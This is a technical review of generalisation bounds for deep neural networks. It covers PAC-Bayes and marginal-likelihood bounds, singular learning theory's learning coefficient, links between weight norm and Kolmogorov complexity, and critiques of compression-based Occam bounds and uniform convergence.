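Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, prove a bound for two-class problems that the network can fit perfectly. If the learner draws a function from the posterior just described, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, and at least 1 − γ over the draw,

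−ln(1 − expected error) < (ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)) / (n − 1).

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, δ and γ are both 0.01, and ln(1/P(S)) is 2,000 nats. A random network would then fit the training set with a probability of about 10^(−869), yet the expected error is at most 18.3%. If P(S) is instead 2^(−10,000), the probability of guessing every label correctly, the bound is about 50%, the error rate of random guessing.

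The usual PAC-Bayes bound limits only the average error of functions drawn from the posterior, but this bound holds for almost every such function individually. It assumes that the learner draws its function from the posterior. In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that stochastic gradient descent picks almost uniformly among the weight settings that give no training errors.

The theorem can also be used with a weaker assumption, that training never produces any set of functions more than a million times as often as sampling from the posterior does. Making γ a million times smaller then restores the guarantee and adds only 13.8 nats, which is small next to 2,000. Nobody has proved such a limit for gradient descent, but Mingard and colleagues found that training and sampling from the posterior produced similar functions in their Boolean problem. They cite an earlier study that found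 the same with other datasets and architectures.

ln(1/P(S)) is also the length in nats of a prequential code, in which the sender encodes each label using the posterior based on the earlier labels. The bound therefore reflects errors made throughout learning as well as the final error. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that if the error falls in proportion to n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, the bound eventually falls at the same rate. Under an extra condition on the variance of the predictions, it approaches 1/(1 − α) times the true error. For α = 0.5, that is twice the true error.

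A learner that predicts the first 1,000 labels badly and all later ones perfectly can have a low marginal likelihood even if its final error is low. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) accepts that a higher marginal likelihood can give a stronger guarantee, but argues that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks have only a limited connection to the marginal likelihood or to generalisation.

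### Infinitely wide networks

Nobody can estimate a probability of 10^(−869) by drawing random networks, so Valle-Pérez and Louis approximate the network by one with infinitely wide layers. In a very wide network with random weights, each output is the sum of many small contributions, so the outputs for any set of images follow a joint normal distribution. A random function with this property is called a Gaussian process. The images and the architecture determine the correlations between outputs for different images.

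Suppose the sign of the output decides the class, and the outputs for two images have a correlation of 0.9. A random network puts both images in the first class with probability 0.43, or 1.2 bits. It puts the first image in the first class and the second in the other with probability 0.07, or 3.8 bits. P(S) is the corresponding probability for all n labels together. Valle-Pérez and Louis calculate it with a further approximation, so their figures are estimates of the bound, not strict guarantees.

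They tested 19 architectures on five image datasets, with the classes regrouped into two. The estimated bound rose as they corrupted more labels, and it usually ranked the datasets correctly when the training set was large enough. As the training set grew, the bound and the test error fell at about the same rate. In one case the bound followed a sudden drop in a fully connected network's error between 4,000 and 15,000 examples, but other architectures did not typically show such close agreement.

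The width is infinite, so the number of weights per layer does not appear in the bound. The bound therefore avoids a major weakness of weight-based bounds, which tend to get worse as networks grow. It also means, as Valle-Pérez and Louis acknowledge, that the bound can't explain why changing the width or the optimiser improves generalisation.

The approximation also leaves out learned features. During ordinary training, the hidden layers can change so that images of the same class produce similar internal signals, even if those signals initially differed greatly. In the Gaussian process, the correlations between images are fixed before any labels arrive, and the labels affect the prediction for a new image only through its correlations with the training images. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, write that their methods are unlikely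 to explain how feature learning improves generalisation. In the 2025 version, they say that feature learning probably helps explain why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets. The Gaussian process may therefore describe training poorly for a network that relies heavily on learned features.

### How quickly the region of good weights shrinks

Singular learning theory, developed mainly by Sumio Watanabe, measures the share of weight space that gives nearly the same predictions, and it does not assume that the network is infinitely wide. For models that output probabilities, the measure has to include predictions that are nearly the same, because two settings of the weights can give almost identical probabilities without computing exactly the same function.

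Let V(ε) be the share of weight space in which the expected loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m − 1),

where c is a constant. The exponent λ, called the learning coefficient, measures how quickly the good region shrinks as the tolerance gets tighter. The number m, called the multiplicity, makes a smaller correction.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use this law to construct a two-part code. The sender first names a region of good weights, which takes log(1/V(ε)), and then encodes the data with a model from that region. Increasing the tolerance ε shortens the first part but adds up to about nε to the second. With ε proportional to 1/n, the addition stays constant however much data there is. For n examples, the code then exceeds the ideal one, which uses the true distribution, by

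λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a constant.

Suppose a model has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, each between −1 and 1 with a uniform prior, and the best possible loss is zero. The last two columns give log₂(1/V(ε)) for ε = 1/n:

| Loss | V(ε) | λ | Bits for n = 10,000 | Bits for n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε/4 | 1 | 13.6 | 20.3 |
| w₁² | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 6.6 | 10.0 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2) | 1/4 | 2.4 | 4.0 |

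The loss w₁² + w₂² is low only when both weights are close to zero, so the low-loss region is a small disc. With w₁², the second weight has no effect and the region is a strip. With w₁²w₂⁴, the loss is low if either weight is close enough to zero, and it is especially flat around w₂ = 0. There are two weights in all three cases, but the description grows more slowly as data accumulate when λ is lower.

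Curvature affects only the constant term. If the loss is 100w₁² + w₂² instead of w₁² + w₂², the good region is ten times smaller and takes 3.3 more bits to specify, whatever n is, but λ is still 1. Multiplying a weight by a constant, as in the rescaling examples, also leaves λ unchanged.

When each setting of the weights gives a different distribution, λ is d/2, where d is the number of weights, and the formula becomes the classical (d/2) log n. Neural networks have many settings that give the same distribution, which makes λ smaller. In Bayesian learning, λ/n is also the leading term in the expected excess loss on new data.

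Urdshals and colleagues prove their theorem for independent examples, and assume that the network can express the true distribution exactly and never gives an outcome a probability below some fixed minimum. The theorem describes what happens as n grows while the network stays the same size. The constant added to λ log n can depend on the network. If it were one bit per weight, it would add a billion bits for a model with a billion weights. So λ log n alone can't replace the description length in an Occam bound.

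### Measuring the learning coefficient in Pythia

For a large network, researchers estimate λ by sampling. They let the weights vary randomly, with a pull towards low loss and towards their trained values, and measure how much the loss rises on average. A small rise indicates a large region of low-loss weights and a low λ.

Urdshals and colleagues compared these estimates with how well Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters tolerated quantisation. At checkpoints throughout training, they rounded the weights to evenly spaced levels and found the smallest number of levels that kept the increase in loss within 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed more levels. The relationship was nearly linear over much of training, and a straight line explained 98% of the variation among the checkpoints included in the fit.

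The correlation is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. Within each model, both quantities rose as training went on, so anything else that grows during training could have produced a similar correlation. The theory also predicts a slightly different relationship,

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε),

in which λ is proportional to the logarithm of the number of levels, whereas the straight line relates λ to the number of levels itself. Over a narrow range, the two may look much the same. With ε = 0.5, the formula also gives at most half a bit per weight, since λ is at most d/2, but choosing between even two levels takes one bit. The results therefore support λ as a guide to which checkpoints are easier to compress, not as a way to calculate their size.

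Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates depend on the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true values, which nobody knows for large transformers. Their experiments compare λ with compressibility, not with the generalisation gap.

### Weight norms and program length

In Solomonoff's theory, a program's prior probability halves with each extra bit of length. Researchers often train networks with weight decay, which penalises large weights. This raises the question of whether small weights correspond to short programs.

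Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a connection for looped transformers. These apply the same block of layers repeatedly and gain memory at each step, so they can run any program. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum size. Let N(f) be the smallest possible sum of |weight/δ|^p over all such networks that compute the function f, for a fixed power p of at least 1. Then

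N(f) / (K(f)/log₂ K(f)) → 1 as K(f) → ∞,

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f. The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks:

- **From network to program.** Each non-zero weight adds at least 1 to the sum, so a network with a sum of N has at most N non-zero weights. After removing unused units, it takes about log₂ N bits to give the position of each one. The whole network then has a description of about N log₂ N bits.
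- **From program to network.** The positions of the non-zero entries in a large, mostly empty matrix can store a program. For a very long program of K bits, each position carries nearly log₂ K bits, so the matrix needs about K/log₂ K non-zero weights. A small additional circuit reads the program from the matrix, and the transformer runs it.

The limit is exact, but Musat's construction approaches it slowly. For a program of a million bits, K/log₂ K is about 50,000, while the construction uses about 375,000 non-zero weights for the matrix alone. Even for a program of a billion bits, it needs almost three times as many as K/log₂ K.

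Musat also derives Occam bounds in which the weight norm replaces description length. In addition to the main term, these bounds contain the norm multiplied by an unspecified constant C. Without a value for C, nobody can calculate a limit on a particular network's error.

The connection also applies only to the network with the smallest norm, and gradient descent may not find that network. For weight decay to compress as well as Solomonoff's prior in the limit, its strength has to match the total description length of the best solution and the data, which is unknown in advance. The theorem does not cover transformers that run a fixed number of layers.

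Musat tried to extend the result from the smallest network to a whole prior but did not succeed. The prior draws every weight in a looped transformer independently at random, and the network grows without limit. If the expected number of non-zero weights also grows without limit, the probability of drawing a network with a small norm falls to zero. If that number stays finite, almost none of the networks ever produce output. Musat leaves open whether the first type of prior could still produce a useful distribution over programs. The Boolean experiments avoid these problems because their networks have a fixed size and always give an answer.

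*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* instead bases the prior on programs. It identifies transformer weight settings that compute the same functions as particular programs, and assigns those settings probabilities based on the functions' algorithmic complexity. The first part of the resulting two-part code is as long as the shortest program that computes the function within limits on time and memory.

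The paper calls such a family of codes asymptotically optimal. As the limits on time and memory increase, the shortest total description length falls towards that of the best two-part code based on unrestricted programs. This guarantee is relative to a chosen universal machine. It concerns the best model in the family, not the one that training finds, so it does not give a description length for an ordinary trained transformer. Musat reports that the paper also proposes an objective that training could minimise to look for low-complexity transformers.

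## How loose the bounds are and which network they describe

Critics make four separate complaints about these bounds. The bounds are far above the true error. Many apply to a compressed copy of the network, not to the network people use. Their complexity terms can stay the same when the data get harder. And they cannot be low for a network that has memorised wrongly labelled examples, however well it predicts. Fixing one problem may not fix the others. For example, a sharper inequality would lower the bound, but the bound would still apply only to the compressed copy.

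### Two sources of looseness

About 32 percentage points of the 58.2% bound for CIFAR-10 are the compressed network's training error, and about 26 come from the complexity term. A sharper inequality could reduce only the complexity term.

Zhang and Louis used Lotfi and colleagues' method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 to measure how the two parts of the bound change as the training set grows. The quantised network's training error rose until it was close to its test error, while the KL divergence stayed almost flat. They argue that such a bound mostly measures how good the compression is, not how well the original network generalises. They also object that a nearly constant complexity term cannot reflect what the network gains from more data.

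The KL divergence stays flat partly because each of the CIFAR-10 plots uses a single subspace dimension, 3,500 in the main test and 10,000 in another. A list of 3,500 quantised numbers takes about 10,000 bits, whether there are 5,000 images or 50,000. So few adjustable numbers can fit a small training set closely but not a large one, which is why the training error rises as images are added. The complexity term in the bound still shrinks, because the formula divides the description length by the number of images. For 10,000 bits, the general Occam bound limits the gap to 83 percentage points with 5,000 images and 26 with 50,000.

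When Lotfi and colleagues computed their published bounds, they let the dimension and the number of quantisation levels vary and kept the best combination for each dataset:

| Dataset | Subspace dimension | Levels | Compressed size | Bound on expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 7 | 0.4 KB | 11.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2,500 | 7 | 0.8 KB | 32.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,500 | 11 | 1.3 KB | 36.1% |
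| CIFAR-10 | 3,500 | 7 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 11 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% |

A code that adapts in this way does get longer on harder data. It also separates structured data from shuffled data, since the bound was 100% at every dimension when the labels were shuffled. These results predate Zhang and Louis's criticism, and they weaken the claim that the complexity term is insensitive but don't entirely refute it. The networks differed between datasets, and the descriptions for SVHN and CIFAR-10 are almost the same length although the bounds are 22 percentage points apart, so most of that difference must come from the training error. The results also don't show whether the best dimension grows with the number of images from a single dataset, as the best spam rule grew when emails accumulated.

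The objection about training error is harder to answer. The bound explains why a rough classifier that gets a third of its training images wrong does not do much worse on new ones, but not how the original network gets 95% of new images right.

### Measures that do not notice harder data

Zhang and Louis have a stronger case against measures that depend on the size of the weights. One of these comes from a PAC-Bayes bound with a normal prior centred on zero:

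√((‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10) / n),

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and σ is the amount of noise added to them. Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50 with the same settings on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The three test errors were clearly different and fell at different rates as the training set grew, fastest on MNIST. The measure took nearly the same values on all three datasets, with either of two optimisers.

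Wrong labels did not have a consistent effect on it either. With 10,000 training images and the optimiser Adam, the measure rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 as the share of corrupted labels grew. At a tenth of the learning rate, it fell slightly and then rose again, staying near 8. With stochastic gradient descent, it stayed between 12 and 13. All these values are above 1, so they are vacuous as limits on an error rate, and the measure could be useful only for comparisons. Here, the training settings affected it more than the data did.

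Zhang and Louis measured this instability by comparing pairs of training runs whose test errors were within one percentage point. The typical pair differed by a factor of about 1.7 in this measure and 2.9 in the path norm, which sums the products of squared weights along paths through the network. A version of the PAC-Bayes measure that accounts for weight size differed by only about 9%. The parameter count did not differ at all, yet Zhang and Louis point out that it is a poor measure of complexity, so a good measure needs more than stability.

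Zhang and Louis also found a way to inflate the weights without changing the predictions. In some networks with normalisation layers, multiplying all the trained weights by a positive number leaves the function unchanged. They proved that if the learning rate in such a network grows exponentially and the weight decay changes to match, the network computes the same function at every step as in ordinary training, but its weights are larger by a factor of α^(−t) after t steps, for a chosen α slightly below 1. With α = 0.9995, they are about 150 times as large after 10,000 steps. In experiments, the norm-based measures rose by many orders of magnitude while the test error barely changed. A quantised code with a learned codebook largely avoids this rescaling problem, because the levels can grow with the weights without using more bits.

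The marginal-likelihood bound, which uses the probability that a random network fits the training labels, did much better. It ranked the three datasets correctly, followed the different slopes of their learning curves and rose smoothly as the share of wrong labels increased. For a fully connected network on MNIST, the bound was 14.2% and the test error about 3%. Applying one fixed shuffle to the pixels of every image changed neither number, as expected for a fully connected network. Shuffling each image's pixels independently destroyed the pattern, raising the test error to about 50% and the bound to 53.2%.

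The comparison is not exactly like for like because, for technical reasons, Zhang and Louis computed the function-based bound on two-class versions of the datasets. They also acknowledge that the bound is stable partly because it leaves out the optimiser, the learning rate and learned features, and they recommend it only as a reference for testing other measures.

### The ranking studies

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) and *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) had earlier compared measures on a larger scale. According to Zhang and Louis, such comparisons often checked only whether a new training setting moved the measure and the network's generalisation in the same direction. No measure succeeded for every kind of change. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic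 Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, report that Jiang and colleagues examined more than a dozen bounds and found none that was tight throughout. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) cites evidence that many complexity measures are negatively correlated with generalisation, so they tend to rank networks in the wrong order.

These findings apply directly to PAC-Bayes bounds with normal priors over the weights. Zhang and Louis took their categories of measures from the two studies: weight norms, margins, distances from the initial weights, flatness, PAC-Bayes terms and parameter counts. None of these is the length of a code from which a receiver could rebuild a quantised network. Both studies also came before the subspace codes of 2022 and the requential codes of 2026, so they did not test how well those codes rank networks. The closest test is Yang and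 colleagues' comparison of regret with the generalisation gap, but regret is not a valid code length for a network.

### Memorised noise

Better compression cannot remove the problem of noisy labels. Suppose a rule assigns one of two labels to each of 50,000 images, and then each label has a 10% chance of being flipped. A network fits all the resulting labels. A receiver who already knows the rule could use the network to find out exactly which labels were flipped. The information in that list is

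0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.469 bits per image,

or about 23,450 bits in total. On average, the network's description must be at least this long in any code fixed in advance, even one designed by someone who knew the rule.

The general Occam bound for 23,450 bits is 40.3%, but the network's true error may be only 10%. If it follows the rule on new images, it predicts as well as anyone could and disagrees only with the 10% of new labels that are flipped. The formula for networks with no training errors gives a bound of 32.5%. The sharpest version of that formula, which doesn't replace (1 − p)^n by e^(−np), gives 27.8%, still almost three times that 10%. Describing the rule itself takes further bits, which raises all three bounds.

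More data does not help, because each new image adds 0.469 bits of noise. The bound would still be about 40% with five million images. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the general bound reaches 50%, the error rate of random guessing, although the network's true error may be only 20%.

Adding noise to the weights does not avoid the problem either. If every network in the posterior Q fits all the flipped labels, the KL divergence is on average at least 16,250 nats, which is the same amount of information. The way out is to stop fitting the noise. By a standard result of information theory, fitting the labels with a training error of e takes at least H(0.1) − H(e) bits of noise per image, where H is the entropy of a two-way choice and e is at most 10%:

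| Training error on the noisy labels | Minimum bits for the noise | General Occam bound, noise alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23,450 | 40.3% |
| 2% | 16,400 | 35.7% |
| 5% | 9,100 | 30.2% |
| 10% | 0 | 10.7% |

With a further 1,000 bits for the rule, the bound in the last row becomes 18.4%. Anyone searching for the lowest bound would therefore choose a compressed copy that ignores the flipped labels. That bound may be good, but it does not apply to the network that memorised them. Better compression cannot close the gap between copy and original here, because the original contains information about the flipped labels that the copy lacks.

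This limit matters most for classifiers trained until they make no errors on imperfectly labelled data. A language model trained on each text only once has much less opportunity to memorise the unpredictable parts.

### A simple rule with a complicated remainder

A network can contain such training-specific information even when all the labels are correct. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, constructed an example in which such information makes all uniform convergence bounds fail. These bounds limit the difference between training error and expected error for every model in a class at once.

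They first trained fully connected networks on MNIST, one image at a time, until 99% of the training images were correct by a fixed margin. As the number of training images n grew, the test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43). But the distance between the initial and final weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4, and two published norm-based bounds grew as n^0.68. When the networks were trained in batches of 32 images, the bounds fell with n, but with an exponent only about half that of the test error.

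The growing distance also affects description lengths, because the KL divergence from a normal prior centred on the initial weights includes the squared distance, which grows at least as fast as n^0.8. If the width of the prior stays the same, that part of the complexity term shrinks no faster than n^(−0.1), so ten times as much data would reduce it by at most about a fifth.

Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few useful coordinates that determine its label and a very large number D of noisy coordinates unrelated to it. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step. The weights on the useful coordinates then point in the right direction, while those on the noisy coordinates equal the sum of the training inputs' noise vectors, each multiplied by the sign of its input's label.

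Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and a million noisy coordinates. Multiply the classifier's output by the correct label, 1 or −1, so that a positive result means a correct answer. The results are then as follows:

| Input | From the useful coordinates | From the noisy coordinates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 4 | about 0, give or take 1 | correct |
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | correct |
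| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | wrong |

The classifier is almost always right on new examples, but it misclassifies every training example if the noise in those examples is reversed. The reversed dataset is as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric around zero.

A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small fraction δ of possible training sets, but it must hold for every classifier that training produces from the remaining sets, measured on every one of those sets. The reversed datasets are too numerous to exclude, so the bound must cover a classifier whose expected error is near zero but whose error on one of the remaining sets is 100%. The bound therefore cannot be much below 100%, even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, all of them accurate.

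The theorem covers bounds that limit how far training and test error can differ in either direction. The general Occam bound does so if its failure probability is doubled, since Hoeffding's inequality is symmetric. Nagarajan and Kolter argue that PAC-Bayes bounds fail here too. If the Occam bound is near 100%, any code fixed in advance must need almost 2.9 bits per training example to describe the full classifier. The zero-error version uses the same description length, so it is also vacuous.

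A copy of the classifier with all the noisy weights set to zero has a short description and a low error, but Nagarajan and Kolter show that no uniform convergence argument can extend the copy's bound to the original. They suspect that compression and added noise give good bounds for deep networks because both remove a similar noisy component. The bounds for deep networks in their 2019 survey either were large or applied only to modified networks. Zhou and colleagues state that their own bound applies only to a modified network.

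To test whether trained networks behave like the linear example, Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to tell which of two spheres a point came from. The spheres were in 1,000 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.1. The network learned the task well from as many as 65,000 examples. But when they moved every training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified essentially all of them. Its boundary was accurate overall but bent around each training point.

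This evidence comes from one artificial task, and they caution that uniform convergence may still work with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* reports that later work obtained uniform convergence results in similar settings, but only for a substitute predictor or under restricted conditions.

A bound can also avoid this problem by using fresh data. In the linear example, the original and the simplified copy agree on almost every new input, which a sample of new, unlabelled inputs would show. Bazinet and colleagues' disagreement bound uses such a sample, so it can succeed where uniform convergence over the training set fails.

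### Bounds for the unmodified network

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* aims to bound the error of the original network, rather than a compressed copy, using only the training data. The method divides the input space into K regions and counts the training examples in each. The bound is the training error plus terms that depend on these counts, K, the number of training examples n, and the permitted probability that the bound fails. The paper reports non-vacuous bounds for 30 ImageNet networks with up to 600 million parameters. For one large vision transformer with a validation error of 20%, the bound is 30%.

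If valid, such a bound answers the objection completely, because it requires no copy and no noise. But in the computable version, the terms added to the training error do not depend on the network, so two networks with the same training error get the same bound, even if one learned the true labels and the other memorised random ones.

This raises a doubt about the theorem itself. The large Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random ImageNet labels had a training error of 4.8%, and its expected error must be about 99.9%. The vision transformer's bound adds at most 30 percentage points to the training error, so with the same regions and images, the memorising network would get a bound of at most 35%. Unless some further condition excludes that network, the bound cannot hold for it. The proof may fail where it replaces the trained network with a fixed one, because the training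 examples are no longer independent draws given the network they produced. Using held-out examples would avoid this problem, but then Hoeffding's inequality for a single model would be enough.

Even if the theorem holds, it does not explain generalisation. The paper recommends the computable bound for certifying a network, not for understanding it. The more general version includes a term for the network's behaviour, but that term uses the network's expected loss in each region. It can therefore show where the errors are, but not explain why the expected error is low.

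The bounds for original networks from Bazinet et al. and Göring et al. use data kept out of training. This avoids the doubt about validity, but the bounds do not explain generalisation either.

### Why no bound is tight everywhere

Some looseness is unavoidable. Gastpar and colleagues call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution of data. They prove that, for very flexible models, no bound that depends only on the trained model, the training set and the model class can be uniformly tight.

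To see why, suppose there are 100 images, each with one of two labels, and a network that can produce all 2^100 labellings. The training set contains 50 of the images. One algorithm always returns the same labelling, which happens to be correct, so its error is zero. Another fits the 50 training labels and labels the rest at random, so it gets an average of 25 of the 100 images wrong. Both can return the same network from the same training set. A bound computed from only the network and the training set then has the same value for both algorithms, so it differs from the average error of at least one of them by 12.5 percentage points or more.

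Occam bounds fit this description, since they use only the trained network, its training error and a fixed code. Gastpar and colleagues count some compression bounds, including Arora and colleagues' bound, among those affected, though they acknowledge this is debatable. But an Occam bound does not need to be uniformly tight. The theorem concerns labellings drawn at random, and at most one in 2^50 of these has a codeword of 50 bits or fewer. For nearly all the others an Occam bound is vacuous, as it should be. The theorem does not rule out a tight bound for the rare labellings with short descriptions.

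A bound that also accounts for the learning algorithm can do better, but Gastpar and colleagues prove a second limit. If an algorithm learns some rules well and the class is rich enough, no estimate of its error can be accurate for all distributions. They illustrate this with linear functions in arithmetic modulo 11. Any two of these functions agree on only one input in 11, so a learner has an error of either zero or about 91%. For a natural group of learners, an estimate based on the algorithm and the training set has at most a 60% chance of being within 45 percentage points of the true error. Choosing between the two possible errors by coin toss would give a 50% chance. This limit also applies to description lengths measured from the training run.

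Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound name the distributions for which it is tight, or state assumptions about the algorithm that rule out the cases where it is loose. Choosing a prior partly meets the first recommendation, because giving short codewords to some functions and long ones to others determines on which problems the bound can be low.

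## Whether the bounds explain generalisation or assume it

The Occam bound holds for any code fixed before training. One such code might give a simple rule a one-bit codeword and an intricate network a million-bit one. If the two codewords were swapped before training, the bound would still hold. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.01, it would then limit the intricate network's generalisation gap to 0.73 percentage points, but its limit for the simple rule would be 263 percentage points, which is vacuous.

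The swap would rarely help in practice. An intricate network chosen before seeing the data almost certainly fits the training labels badly, so a small gap between training and expected error would mean that its expected error is also high. The theorem does not require a network to be simple in the everyday sense, but a guarantee of low error requires both a short codeword and a low training error. Such a guarantee is therefore available only when the training data are fitted well by a network to which the prior had already given high probability.

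Critics conclude that the bounds assume what they are supposed to explain. Defenders answer that some codes are less arbitrary than others, and that these codes give short descriptions of both real data and trained networks.

### How far a universal language helps

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't rule out such swaps. Changing the programming language changes every description length by at most a constant, but that constant can be enormous. For example, we can make a new language by putting a 1 in front of every program in an ordinary language and using the codeword 0 for the intricate network. The new language can still express every program, and everything else becomes only one bit longer. But an interpreter for it, written in the old language, has to contain the whole network, so the constant is about a million bits.

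In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that switching between the programming languages people use changes description length by at most a small constant. A compiler from one language to another is typically kilobytes at most, which is negligible beside datasets that can run to terabytes.

However, invariance is a poor answer for small image datasets, because the bound divides the description length by the number of examples. The CIFAR-10 training set takes up about 150 megabytes but has only 50,000 images, so a description of 1 KB allows a gap of 24 percentage points. The best compressed network for CIFAR-10 takes only 1.2 KB, and a change of language could double that. Invariance is a good answer for large language models because they are trained on far more examples. With the 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, the same kilobyte would add at most about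 0.01 bits per token to the bound.

In practice, the published bounds don't rely on invariance. Wilson uses one particular code, counting only the bits of the stored file and treating the architecture and the script that loads the model as given.

### Simplicity as a label

Domingos (1999), in *The Role of Occam's Razor in Knowledge Discovery*, objected to how people interpreted the 1987 theorem. The theorem shows that if someone picks a small set of models in advance and one of them happens to fit the data, that model will probably do well on new data. It gives no guidance on which models to put in the set. Herrmann (2020), in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, proved a very similar theorem that, interpreted the same way, would justify preferring complex hypotheses.

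Sterkenburg and colleagues extend this criticism to deep learning. Classical theory connects generalisation to the capacity of a class of models, and the members of a low-capacity class need not be simple. Ten intricate networks chosen in advance form a very small class, and with 50,000 examples none of them is likely to have a generalisation gap above 0.83 percentage points. Conversely, the functions sin(αx) have a single parameter α, but they can separate arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. Capacity, unlike the description length of an individual model, doesn't depend on how the models are written down.

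They argue that recent explanations of deep learning have three steps. The first identifies a bias in training towards some of the networks that fit the data. The second calls this a bias towards simplicity, and the third assumes that simplicity is good for prediction. That assumption is substantive, but the word "simplicity" makes it look like a familiar principle of method.

They discuss compression bounds as a possible exception, because these do apply to individual models. But they argue that such bounds are tight only when the models that fit the data are also compressible under the chosen prior. The link to generalisation therefore depends on an assumption about the learning problem. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) supplied this assumption by appealing to the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets.

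Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to justify the assumption. The first is to claim that the world is simple, but they find so general a claim hard to believe. The second is to argue that the way people collect and organise data may produce datasets with simple patterns. The third is to defend the assumption one field at a time. Batterman and Woodward, for example, attribute the success of networks on images to specific statistical regularities in real photographs.

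This criticism applies to the general claim that simple models generalise better. It doesn't invalidate a bound for a particular network, because anyone can measure that network's description length without assuming it will be short.

### Trading fit for simplicity

In separate work from 2026, Sterkenburg defends a preference for simplicity without assuming that the world is simple. The defence concerns structural risk minimisation, a rule for choosing among models that are sorted into classes before the data are seen. The rule picks the model with the lowest sum of training error and a penalty that grows with the capacity of the model's class.

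Suppose there are 100 nested classes, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. A learner could ignore the classes and pick whichever model has the lowest training error. Theory guarantees that this learner's expected error will probably exceed that of the best available model by no more than a certain margin. The table compares that margin with the one for a learner that uses the penalty, calculated from Sterkenburg's formula with a failure probability of 5%:

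| VC dimension of the class containing the best model | Margin with the penalty, relative to the margin without it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 25 | 56% |
| 50 | 75% |
| 75 | 90% |
| 100 | 102% |

The penalty gives a much stronger guarantee if the best model is in an early class, and one only 2% weaker if it is in the last class. The penalty is therefore worth using even for someone with no opinion about which class contains the best model.

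Sterkenburg also points out that when the bet fails, the rule selects either a model with a high training error or one from a late class. The researcher can see either result and so knows to start again with different classes. This is another reason the rule is useful, and it holds whether or not the truth is simple.

A similar strategy works for codes. A researcher can spend one bit on indicating which of two codes a description uses, one that favours simple rules or one that treats all models alike. Every description is then at most one bit longer than in the better of the two codes. But the same guarantee would hold if the first code favoured intricate networks instead. Sterkenburg accepts that the theory doesn't determine how to divide models into classes or which models to favour. The argument also covers only learners that give up some fit for simplicity, and networks trained to zero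 error don't obviously do that.

### Evidence that data and networks match

No-free-lunch theorems show why a learner must prefer some models to others. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of nine inputs out of ten, and each label is 0 or 1. Of the 1,024 ways to label all ten, two match the labels it has seen, and they differ on the tenth. If all 1,024 are equally likely, no method can predict the last label with more than 50% accuracy. David Wolpert proved a general version in 1996, in which every learner has the same average accuracy on unseen examples over all possible problems.

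Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, restate the problem in terms of description length. If n labels are drawn uniformly at random from C classes, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier with a K-bit description has an average training loss of at least

log₂ C − (K + 2 log₂ K + log₂(1/δ) + c)/n bits per label,

where c is a small constant that depends on the language. For 50,000 images in ten classes and a classifier of 10,000 bits, the loss can't fall much below 3.12 bits, compared with 3.32 for uniform guessing.

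Real labels are much more compressible than random ones. Lotfi and colleagues' code for the CIFAR-10 labels was 11.7 KB shorter than a direct list. The chance of saving that much on uniformly random labels is below 2^(−95,000). Goldblum and colleagues also compressed the labels of most of the tabular datasets they tried.

This shows only that the labels aren't uniformly random, which few people would have doubted. Goldblum and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence for the larger claim that datasets from unrelated fields share a tendency towards low complexity, and that networks have it too.

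In one experiment, researchers trained convolutional networks on tabular data, including records for predicting flight delays and clicks on advertisements, by turning each row into an image with one pixel per feature. Neighbouring pixels had no meaningful relationship, so the networks' design should have been a handicap. The networks still learned, and their compression bounds came close to their test errors. Their success can't have come from a preference for local patterns in photographs. However, a bound close to a network's test error doesn't show that the network is the best choice for the task. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite work by Teney and colleagues, who found that the simplicity preference of standard ReLU networks suits image classification but not tabular data.

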